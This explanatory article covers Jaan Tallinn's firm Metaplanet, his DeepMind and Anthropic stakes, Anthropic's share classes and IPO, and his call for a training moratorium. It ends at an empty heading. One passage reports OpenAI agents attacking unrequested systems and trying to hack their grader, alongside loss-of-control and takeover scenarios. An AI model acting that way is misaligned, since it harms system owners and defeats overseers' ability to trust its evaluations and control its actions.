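# Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, and its stakes in AI labs

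## Jaan Tallinn, his investment firm and what it holds

Metaplanet Holdings OÜ is an Estonian private limited company that the programmer Jaan Tallinn owns and uses to invest in technology startups. It had three employees in 2024. It attracts interest mainly because Tallinn invested early in two leading artificial intelligence laboratories, DeepMind in London and Anthropic in San Francisco, and also warns that AI may soon cause human extinction. The Tokyo-listed company Metaplanet, which holds about 43,000 bitcoin according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), is unrelated.

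Tallinn, born in 1972, has a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu. He became known as a founding engineer of the peer-to-peer file-sharing program Kazaa and then of Skype, the internet calling service. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and, at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn*. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and AI is the one that concerns Tallinn most. His involvement with Anthropic began in early 2021, when its co-founder Dario Amodei approached him while looking for investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026).

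### Who owns it and who decides

Tallinn owns 99.99% of the company. In the June 2025 register data on regia.ee's *Metaplanet Holdings OÜ*, he holds €1,000,000 of the share capital, his colleague Rauno Miljand holds €46, and the company itself holds €33. These add up to the registered capital of €1,000,079, so there are no other shareholders. A share's claim on profits need not match its nominal size, and investment firms sometimes use very small holdings to give a manager part of the gains. Whether Miljand has such an arrangement is unclear.

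Tallinn has sat on the management board since the company's first day, and Miljand joined him there in November 2022. Either of them can sign any transaction alone, according to krediidiraportid.ee's credit-report page *Metaplanet Holdings OÜ*. Formally, Miljand could therefore commit the company's money without asking Tallinn, but he could hardly keep doing so if Tallinn objected, because Tallinn owns 99.99% of the capital. Keiu Heinpalu, the company's procurator, has a standing power to sign for it in business matters. The deal database MergerLinks lists Miljand as managing partner and Oliver Worsley as chief executive. Worsley does not appear among the officers in the register data, so his title is either out of date or internal.

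Metaplanet entered the Estonian business register on 18 January 2006, but its LinkedIn page and investor databases such as Fundable's *Metaplanet* give 2011 as its founding year. An Estonian rich list from October 2011, *Eesti Rikaste TOP 500* (2011), partly explains the difference. It put Metaplanet's assets at the end of 2010 at 86 million kroons (about €5.5 million), including 70 million in the securities markets, and mentioned continuing investments in US equity funds. At that time Tallinn also part-owned a separate investment firm, ASI, with Priit Kasesalu, Ahti Heinla and Toivo Annus from Skype, and ASI had money in 27 venture projects. Metaplanet seems to have begun as a place for Tallinn to keep and manage savings, and he probably began to run it as a startup investor in 2011.

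### How it invests

An ordinary venture capital fund raises money from outside investors, known as limited partners, and agrees to return it within a fixed period, often about ten years. The managers have to sell their holdings as the end approaches. Metaplanet is an evergreen firm, meaning it has no end date and can reinvest its gains instead of paying them out on a schedule. Its website also mentions a "single LP", or limited partner, who is almost certainly Tallinn. This arrangement lets the firm wait decades for a technology to mature and keep supporting a startup through later funding rounds. No client can press it to sell or keep a stake, so decisions about its holdings are Tallinn's own, unlike those of a fund manager with duties to pension funds or universities.

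The firm's stated policy towards founders is a "no-meddling attitude". Many startups would welcome that, but it constrains an investor who hopes to influence a company's conduct, because it rules out much of what a shareholder might do.

Metaplanet usually invests $500,000 to $3 million at a time and targets the United States, the United Kingdom, Estonia and France, according to OpenVC, a directory that matches founders with investors. It sometimes leads a round, negotiating the terms that the other investors then accept. In the United States it is an exempt reporting adviser, according to Altss' database profile *Metaplanet Holdings*, a status that lets advisers file a limited report with the regulator instead of registering in full.

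Startups sell shares in successive rounds. Pre-seed and seed rounds pay for the first work on a product. The Series A is the first large round of outside investment, and Series B, C and later rounds follow if the company grows. In each round, the startup and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation, the company's value just before the new money goes in. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. An investor's percentage is the amount they invest divided by the post-money valuation. If a startup raises $5 million at a pre-money valuation of $15 million, its post-money valuation is $20 million, and an investor who supplied $2 million of the new money owns 10%.

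That percentage will usually shrink as the startup issues new shares, which is called dilution. If the same startup later raises $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $80 million, the new shares make up a fifth of the enlarged company. Earlier owners who buy none of them keep four fifths of their old percentage, so 10% becomes 8%. Dilution doesn't necessarily make anyone poorer. The 8% is now worth $8 million on paper, four times what the investor paid. Startups also promise shares to employees through options. If 100 million shares exist and options could create 25 million more, an investor with 8 million shares owns 8% of the issued shares but only 6.4% on a fully diluted basis, which counts all the shares that could come into existence. Two accurate reports of the same stake can therefore give different percentages.

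### What it looks for and what it has bought

Metaplanet says its purpose is to back "positive deep technologies that support humanity's long-term survival". Investors use "deep technology" to mean products that rest on new science or difficult engineering. On its website, the firm says it looks for products backed by research and evidence, founders with a mission and a record of getting things done, an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy, and "multi-generational impact" for the benefit of humankind. Unusually for a venture firm, it also funds non-commercial research into lowering the existential risks from AI and other powerful technologies, though Tallinn gives much of his money to such research by other routes.

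Sources disagree on how many companies Metaplanet has backed. Fundable counts 71 investments, including eight rounds the firm led. Pipeseed's profile, *Metaplanet*, lists more than 94 startups and 13 rounds led. The firm itself claimed more than 150 startups as of 2023, and Altss found over 170 names on its website in 2025. Databases tend to miss small, unannounced investments, so the firm's own figure is probably closer to the truth. The figures for exits, meaning sales or stock-market listings that let an investor cash out, are harder to reconcile. The firm claims more than 50 successful exits, while Pipeseed found three. Unannounced sales could account for some of this very large difference.

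Pipeseed classifies 39% of the investments as seed, 29% as Series A and 16% as Series B. Altss calls the portfolio "overwhelmingly concentrated" in AI, computational biology, climate and energy, space, and blockchain infrastructure, though these fields cover a wide range.

Sequent is the most recent AI company linked to Tallinn. It builds AI tools that help developers verify mathematically how their software behaves. Ordinary testing checks a program on some examples, whereas verification aims to prove that the program meets its specification in every case the proof covers. Such proofs become more valuable as AI gets better at finding flaws in software. According to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026), the company raised $2.2 million in pre-seed funding in November 2026 and will start with smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can move money automatically.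 The headline names Tallinn as the backer, but leaves unclear whether he or Metaplanet invested.

Evidence suggests that the firm itself invested in several other companies. DefiLlama's *Metaplanet Holdings*, a page in a database of mostly cryptocurrency-related funding, lists the firm as an investor in Zama's $7.8 million seed round in June 2021. Zama develops homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it. A hospital could use it to have an outside service analyse patient records that the service cannot read. In April 2021 Metaplanet joined a $17 million round for XREX, a financial technology company that works with banks and regulators. In July 2025 it took part in a $6 million Series A for Vok Bikes, an Estonian maker of electric cargo bikes, and in the $23 million Series B of Lightyear, an investment platform with Estonian founders.

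The register also lists Metaplanet's stakes in nine Estonian companies as of June 2025. The largest was 43.55% of Fleep Technologies, which makes a messaging service for teams. Metaplanet also held 15% of Respiray, which makes wearable air purifiers, and 9.86% of Jobbatical, which helps employers move staff between countries. The other six stakes were each below 8%, including 5.22% of Qminder, a queue-management company, and 5.58% of Xolo, which handles paperwork for freelancers.

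Few of these holdings have an obvious bearing on humanity's long-term survival. A share-trading platform and a queue-management system may be sound businesses, but they fit the firm's mission statement only on a generous reading. Metaplanet does say only that "most" of its funding has gone to science-heavy projects, and the Estonian stakes are a small part of a mostly foreign portfolio. Still, the stated criteria are loose enough to admit almost any promising technology company, so they do not by themselves explain why Tallinn invested in an AI lab.

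Lightyear is also an example of how Tallinn's own investments overlap with the firm's, since lists of its backers include both Tallinn and Metaplanet. The distinction matters less for working out whose money is at stake than for reading Metaplanet's accounts, which would leave out anything Tallinn bought in his own name.

### The accounts

Metaplanet's total assets grew more than fivefold between 2019 and 2023. The figures below are in millions of euros, with assets from regia.ee and net results from krediidiraportid.ee. Current assets are cash and assets the company expects to turn into cash within about a year. Long-term stakes in startups would normally count as non-current assets.

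| Year | Current assets | Non-current assets | Total assets | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.3 | 68.9 | 96.3 | – |
| 2020 | 33.0 | 117.7 | 150.7 | – |
| 2021 | 145.3 | 324.2 | 469.5 | +99.8 |
| 2022 | 31.0 | 440.4 | 471.4 | −97.1 |
| 2023 | 65.3 | 443.5 | 508.8 | −19.4 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | −72.2 |

Total assets rose by €319 million in 2021, and the company's €100 million profit explains less than a third of that. The remaining €219 million or so must have come from Tallinn, from lenders, or from gains not recorded in profit. The same subtraction leaves about €99 million for 2022 and €57 million for 2023. These unexplained amounts total about €375 million over the three years, and Tallinn is the most likely source, because the company has a single owner and no outside fund investors. Buying shares in Anthropic would not by itself have raised total assets, because a purchase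 only exchanges cash for shares.

The results must come almost entirely from investments, since the company's only sales revenue in 2022 was €18,000 in rent. A gain of €100 million followed by a loss of €97 million resembles the path of cryptocurrency and technology shares, which rose sharply in 2021 and fell sharply in 2022. Current assets, which usually include holdings a company can sell quickly, also grew and shrank over those two years. This evidence is only suggestive, because one profitable sale followed by write-downs of several weak startups could produce similar totals, and the totals do not separate cryptocurrency from cash or listed shares.

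They also don't show whether Metaplanet values its startup stakes at what it paid or at what they would sell for. The large losses are consistent with either method, because a company that records stakes at cost also writes down those that have lost much of their value. A large gain on a stake it had not sold would indicate that Metaplanet uses market values.

How rich the company looks depends greatly on the method used. In September 2026 the business newspaper Äripäev estimated Tallinn's wealth at €10.3 billion, by far the largest fortune in Estonia, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции и в другие крупные* (2026), an article in its Russian-language edition, Деловые ведомости. The 2011 rich list had placed him joint 60th, with €27.5 million. The new estimate, the first to include his Anthropic stake, is about twenty times Metaplanet's total assets at the end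 of 2023.

Much of that gap may come from the difference in dates, because Anthropic's value had risen almost fifteenfold in a year and a half. If nearly all of the €10.3 billion were Anthropic shares, the same shares would have been worth around €0.7 billion in early 2025, or somewhat more allowing for dilution, which is at least the same order of magnitude as the firm's balance sheet. Accounts from 2023 are in any case a poor guide to what Tallinn owns now. Raivo Sormunen, who helped compile the Äripäev list, said in Äripäev's radio discussion *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal* that next year's estimate depends solely on the price of Anthropic's shares, because they make up most of Tallinn's assets.

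## The stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for at most about $650 million, which ended Tallinn's investment there. His Anthropic shares were worth about $17 billion in late November 2026, according to an estimate based on press reports. They probably carry only about 1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Tallinn joined its Series A, probably in 2011. Other early backers included Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and Peter Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund. It is unclear how much Tallinn paid, what percentage he received, or whether he bought the shares in his own name or through Metaplanet. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he used the fortune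 he made from Skype to invest in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups in all.

Tallinn also sat on DeepMind's board as an investor director, meaning one appointed by the investors. Such a director sees the company's plans and accounts and votes on its major decisions, but has one vote among several. English law requires every director to act for the company as a whole, so an investor director may not simply follow the investors' wishes.

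In January 2014 Google bought all of DeepMind. Reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million, so each 1% of the company brought its owner between $4 million and $6.5 million. Tallinn probably could not have kept his shares, because buyers of private companies usually want full ownership and shareholder agreements commonly let a majority force the rest to sell. DeepMind's founders did get Google to promise an ethics board for AI, but after the sale Google was the sole owner, and there were no outside investors for a director to represent. Tallinn no longer had a vote at the lab or a direct claim on its later growth.

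### Leading Anthropic's first round

Dario Amodei had just left OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research, when he approached Tallinn in early 2021. Anthropic was weeks old and had no product. In May Tallinn led its $124 million Series A. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; the investor James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with the dangers of new technologies.

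Anthropic created 48,574,520 Series A shares at $2.5656 each, according to corporate filings reported in *Anthropic Report* (2024) by Notice.co, a company that tracks the shares of private firms. Together the shares were priced at $124.6 million, close enough to the announced total to suggest that investors bought nearly all of them. The round closed on 23 May 2021.

Press reports put Anthropic's valuation at $550 million without making clear whether that included the $124 million raised in the round. If it did, the round bought about 22.5% of the company (124 ÷ 550). If it did not, the company was worth $674 million after the round, and the round bought about 18.4% (124 ÷ 674).

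These percentages are for all the Series A investors together, and Tallinn's own share of the round is not public. A lead investor often contributes the largest amount, but not necessarily more than half. If Tallinn put in a quarter of the money, for instance, he received between 4.6% and 5.6% of Anthropic. He invested again in April 2022, in a Series B led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

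### How later rounds shrank the percentage

Anthropic has sold new shares many times since 2021, which has diluted the Series A shares. Notice.co's figures allow a rough estimate of the early dilution, because a company's valuation divided by its share price gives the number of shares counted in the valuation. In the Series C of spring 2023, $4 billion divided by $11.23 gives about 356 million shares, and the Series A shares were 13.6% of the company. In the Series D of January 2024, $18.1 billion divided by $30.00 gives about 603 million shares, and the Series A shares were about 8%.

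Even so, the share price had risen almost twelvefold since May 2021, so shares bought then for about $125 million were worth close to $1.5 billion.

The next table tracks the stake of an investor who owned 10% of Anthropic just before September 2025 and bought no more shares. The figures for the private rounds come from Anthropic (2025) for the Series F, GIC (2026) for the Series G, and Anthropic (2026) for the Series H. GIC is the Singaporean state investor that co-led the Series G. The last row combines the stock-market listing with a private sale of shares on the same terms, and values the company at the offer price on a fully diluted basis.

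| Financing | New money | Post-money valuation | Part of the company sold | What 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | 7.1% | 9.3% |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Listing and private sale, November 2026 | about $118bn | about $1,500bn | about 7.7% | 7.4% |

Although the sums were enormous, each financing reduced existing owners' percentage stakes by less than a tenth, because the valuation rose so fast. The real dilution was greater than the table shows, because Anthropic also promised shares to its staff, whose number grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and some of Amazon's investment was in notes, loans that turned into shares when the company listed. For the same reason, nobody can calculate what Tallinn paid in 2021 from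 his present stake without knowing how many shares he bought in each round.

### What the stake is worth

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The offering first comprised 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to 1.127 billion, according to Anthropic's announcement of the closing (2026).

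The shares ended their first day up 17%, at $97.11. Forbes reportedly valued Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion at that price, which works out to roughly 188 million shares.

Tallinn's percentage stake depends on which shares are counted. The final prospectus, the document that sets out a share offering for investors, lists 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing, according to Bercea in *Anthropic IPO*, a guide on a personal-finance website. Employees' options and other promised shares bring the total to about 18.14 billion. On these figures, Tallinn has about 1.4% of the issued shares, or about 1% when the options and promised shares are included.

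Both percentages and the number of shares are estimates based on a single reported valuation, and Forbes may itself have had to estimate the holding. The co-founders' holdings provide one rough check. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, which were worth about $14 billion before the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At that price, about $58 a share, Tallinn's 188 million shares would have been worth about $11 billion. Äripäev's September estimate of €10.3 billion for his whole fortune is in the same range. This agreement mildly supports the estimates, but Äripäev and Forbes could have started from the same guess about his stake.

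If the figure of 188 million is right, Tallinn owns more than three quarters as many shares as each of the company's founders. The first trade, at $111.50, valued his stake at about $21 billion. On 20 November the price closed at $88.91, down 8.4% from the previous day, leaving the stake worth about $16.7 billion. Tallinn had lost roughly $1.6 billion on paper in a day, but his stake was still worth over $1 billion more than at the offer price.

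### Who holds the shares, and when they can be sold

It is unclear whether Tallinn or Metaplanet is the legal owner of the Anthropic shares. Anthropic's Series A announcement named Tallinn himself as the lead investor, and wealth estimates treat the shares as his, but neither shows that he holds them directly. A rich list would count them the same way if they belonged to a company he owns almost entirely. Under US disclosure rules, a newly listed company's prospectus only has to identify shareholders who are directors, senior executives or owners of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and Tallinn's estimated holding is well below 5%.

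Whether Metaplanet holds the shares would matter for tax. An Estonian company generally pays income tax on its profits only when it distributes them, so Metaplanet could sell some of the shares it held and reinvest the whole gain. It would matter very little for control, since Tallinn decides what the firm does.

Tallinn sold no shares in the offering. The seven co-founders supplied all 23.6 million shares offered by existing shareholders, Bercea reports from the prospectus. Tallinn would have had few chances to sell before the listing. Notice.co recorded in 2024 that Anthropic did not allow direct transfers of its stock, so outsiders could get exposure only through intermediate vehicles or contracts for later delivery.

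Tallinn probably cannot sell freely yet. Companies that list usually have existing shareholders sign lock-up agreements, which temporarily bar them from selling so that heavy sales don't depress the share price. Nearly all of Anthropic's earlier investors accepted limits of up to 180 days, while the co-founders and certain holders of more than 0.5% of the fully diluted shares accepted limits of up to 365 days. Tallinn's estimated holding is twice the 0.5% threshold of about 91 million shares, so he may well be subject to the longer limits.

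The limits end in stages. On the first day of trading, only current and former staff, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell. The next release, of up to 303 million shares, comes on 15 December 2026. Others follow through the winter and after each set of quarterly results, and the last comes by 18 November 2027. A holder in the longer group may be able to sell part of a stake within weeks but has to wait up to a year for the rest. Until then, Tallinn cannot turn most of the billions in the wealth estimates into cash by selling shares on the market.

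### Why the stake carries so few votes

In most companies, an investor with 1% of the shares has about 1% of the votes on everything. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of share that separate voting power from financial ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share |
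| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The founders' company holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. All the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, so the founders' company wins even if every other voting shareholder opposes it. The co-founders own about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 13% of those outstanding, and would have far less power if their votes were proportional to their financial stake.

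Shareholders elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, chooses the other four. Its appointees include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, as Anthropic announced. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, for renewable one-year terms, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders have no part in that choice, and the rule that trustees have no financial interest in the company seems to exclude Tallinn from becoming one.

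Tallinn's own voting power can be estimated from the number of Class A shares. Amazon has 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, and the other companies in the private sale also bought Class N shares. Excluding these leaves about 9.5 billion Class A shares. If Tallinn's 188 million shares are all Class A, as an ordinary investor's probably would be, he has 2% of that class and therefore about 1% of the general vote. He can vote on three board seats, which the founders can fill without him, but not on the other four.

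Amazon and Google are much larger investors, together owning more than a quarter of Anthropic, but they have even less say because they have no general votes. Google and other suppliers do have contracts that give them rights over matters such as financing and unpaid rent. Tallinn is not known to have a comparable contract.

The trust's board majority does not give it full control either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through the Class F share and can overrule the trust if they act with the employees. On that reading, the trust would take over in practice only after enough founders had left. An outside shareholder with 1% of the general vote would have little effect on a contest between the founders, staff and trustees.

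Some investors have influence through the board instead. Tallinn had a vote as a director of DeepMind, but he does not appear to have had one at Anthropic. It is unclear whether he is or ever was an observer on Anthropic's board. An observer could hear the directors' plans and argue with them, but could not block anything.

The law gives Tallinn one right that does not depend on winning a vote, the right to sue Anthropic's directors on the company's behalf. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders may sue if they think the directors have neglected that balance. In a private company they need at least 2% of the shares between them, which Tallinn may not have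 had alone, but in a listed company $2 million worth is enough. He now has thousands of times that, but a lawsuit would be hard to win because Delaware law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could have made.

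## Tallinn's warnings of extinction and his call to stop training

Tallinn has about 1% of Anthropic's general vote, which is too little to make the company stop training new models. In December 2026 he called for the whole industry to stop.

Tallinn warned of extinction in an interview with Laura Kuenssberg on her BBC political programme, broadcast on Sunday 6 December. Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) reports that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under their control. "I don't think any government on this planet has now realised" what is coming, he said. In The News International's *Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity* (2026), he grants that governments have become more aware of the danger but says "they're still like nowhere".

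Tallinn's forecast of extinction is conditional, and reports differ on the condition. In Dina's account, it is that humans lose control of AI, while in IBTimes' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026), it is that governments fail to regulate. These are different conditions because companies might keep control without any law, and a bad law might not help them keep it. Tallinn seems to believe that control will fail unless governments act. A subheading in The News International gives a deadline of five years, but that number doesn't appear in the article's quotations from him.

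### The steps of the argument

Tallinn's case has four steps:

1. AI systems already help to build better AI systems.
2. Their capabilities therefore grow exponentially.
3. At some point people can no longer control them.
4. AI that nobody controls causes human extinction.

The first step has the best evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, models would develop their own successors without human guidance. Amodei described a process that was only starting, and in early December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called recursive self-improvement imminent, according to Methven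 (2026), in *Who’ll Fight for Us Fleshbags in a World of Super-Powerful AI?*

The first step does not guarantee exponential growth. Let *C* stand for capability, and suppose that it improves at the rate *dC/dt = kCᵖ*, where *k* sets the overall speed and *p* measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. If *p* = 1, growth is exponential and capability doubles at regular intervals. If *p* is below 1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last or because researchers must wait for chips and experiments, capability still grows, but more slowly than exponentially. If *p* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential until something outside the equation stops it. For example, if capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.69 per year, capability doubles every year with *p* = 1 and is about 1,000 times higher after ten years, compared with only about 20 times higher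 with *p* = ½.

In his quoted remarks, Tallinn gives no measurement that would settle which case applies, and capability is hard to measure. One possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text (lower is better). It is measured before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches a model skills such as coding by rewarding success. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve two days before the broadcast and warned that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, lower than the 0.902 of OpenAI's o3, but o3 was better at mathematics and coding.

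The argument may not need truly exponential growth. Its third step depends on whether AI gets more capable faster than people learn to control it, and that could happen under any of the three growth patterns.

Tallinn offers little argument for the third step, though he could have cited an incident that alarmed Amodei. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents will use means their developers never authorised, but much weaker evidence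 that people could not regain control afterwards.

Tallinn has offered an argument for the fourth step, but no observation could yet confirm it. In a 2019 essay, "Dissident Messages", he treated advanced AI as an environmental risk. Machines do not need the air, water and narrow range of temperatures that people need, so an AI with enough power to reshape its surroundings for its own purposes could make the planet uninhabitable without any hostility towards people. This explains how extinction could happen, but it does not show that an AI would gain such power, or that it would do so within a few years.

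Amodei rejects the pessimism of the last two steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and that good choices can make it "very small". This claim is as hard to prove as Tallinn's forecast. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic outcome without arguing for it.

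### How his view developed

Tallinn became interested in the subject in 2009, after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Yudkowsky argued that an AI smarter than people could improve itself, and that it would not share human values unless its makers worked out how to instil them. Tallinn arranged to meet him and began donating to his research institute. He then helped to found the Cambridge centre in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The core of the December 2026 argument, self-improvement followed by loss of control, has therefore been part of his thinking for at least 17 years. Self-improvement has been partly observed since he first encountered the prediction.

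Tallinn's proposals have become more drastic. In March 2023 he signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs did not pause, and the next month Tallinn told Semafor that the creation of Anthropic was itself "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development.

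In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The statement is better evidence of the institute's position than of Tallinn's. The ban would still allow companies to train AI less capable than that, while the halt Tallinn proposed to the BBC would apply to the training of further models.

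In 2023 Tallinn said he had met nobody at the leading labs who thought there was less than a 1% risk that training a next-generation model would destroy humanity. He was reporting other people's estimates, and he gave only a lower limit. The accounts of the BBC interview contain no percentage, so it is unclear from these remarks whether his own estimate has risen.

Tallinn expects extinction if control fails, which doesn't imply that he puts the overall risk above one half. Someone who gave a 25% chance of losing control, and an 80% chance of extinction if that happened, would share his expectation but put the overall risk from this route at 20%.

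### The moratorium and Amodei's alternative

Tallinn calls for a temporary moratorium during which developers would stop training new models but people could keep using existing ones. The pause would allow time to prepare more cautiously for the next steps, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), which summarises a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR. Reports of the interview do not explain who would enforce the moratorium or what would have to happen before training resumed.

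A moratorium on training would have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier, and a moratorium on pretraining alone would create the same incentive. Even if the moratorium covered both stages, existing models could help researchers design better training methods and chips for use after the halt, and progress might jump when it ended. Tallinn's plan would therefore interrupt AI building AI without completely stopping it.

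Tallinn described it as a step in the right direction when the Trump administration, which generally favours light regulation, stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. This shows that a government can restrain a leading lab. But an unreleased model may still help its developer build the next one, so blocking a release does little about the process that worries him most.

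Six days before the broadcast, Amodei had proposed a milder measure, legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. He considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, because the technology has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

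Anthropic also voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

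This is far from a moratorium. If a lab produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by between a third and a half. If each generation still brings the same proportional gain, growth remains exponential, with a longer doubling time. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

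Whether that is enough depends on what people do with the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause "made little sense" because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His point about technical research is fair, but a pause in 2023 would also have given governments time to write rules and build inspection bodies, and Tallinn's complaint is that governments are unprepared.

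### Replies to Tallinn

Some critics dismiss stark predictions about AI as advertising, because they imply that the products are very powerful. The BBC noted this objection alongside Tallinn's warning. The objection applies less to him than to a chief executive who predicts danger and keeps launching models. Tallinn wants training to stop, which would probably reduce the value of his multibillion-dollar stake in Anthropic, because investors value the company largely for its future growth.

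Other critics think that calls for rules help the largest developers protect their lead. This objection applies more directly to Tallinn's proposal, because if existing models stay on sale while nobody may train better ones, the companies that are ahead when training stops, including Anthropic, will stay ahead. Any such motive would be a reason to examine the design of a moratorium closely, but it wouldn't affect whether the extinction forecast is correct.

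In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raised a related objection to Amodei's September essay, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself when Amodei's own company was winning the race. Tallinn would presumably answer that governments should decide, since he told the BBC that they must act.

The British government replied the same day. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds called the concerns "hyperbolic" on Sky News and told the radio station LBC that he did not think a pause was possible, partly because the leading firms are American, Methven reports. He said on Kuenssberg's programme that Britain might lose access to the newest models if it passed a law of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he also opposed a legal requirement for independent tests before release, and said that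 no country could pass such a law alone. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed, arguing that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds addresses Tallinn's forecast only with the word "hyperbolic". The rest of his case is about whether Britain could do anything useful by itself, and a halt in Britain would indeed not affect most frontier training. Not all of his colleagues share his calm. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had recently warned MPs of a "dangerous tipping point". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that the possibility of human extinction worried him, according to Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. Metreweli wants testing before release to become normal, but thinks legal regulation would be too slow. These officials take the danger seriously without endorsing Tallinn's timescale or his remedy.

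Some people in the field have given similar dates. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in September that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not explained what anyone should do about it. Tallinn has an answer, but it depends heavily on the US government. In September, President Trump called warnings that AI threatens humanity a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026), although his administration also made the intervention that Tallinn praised.

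## His reasons for investing in AI labs, and the objections

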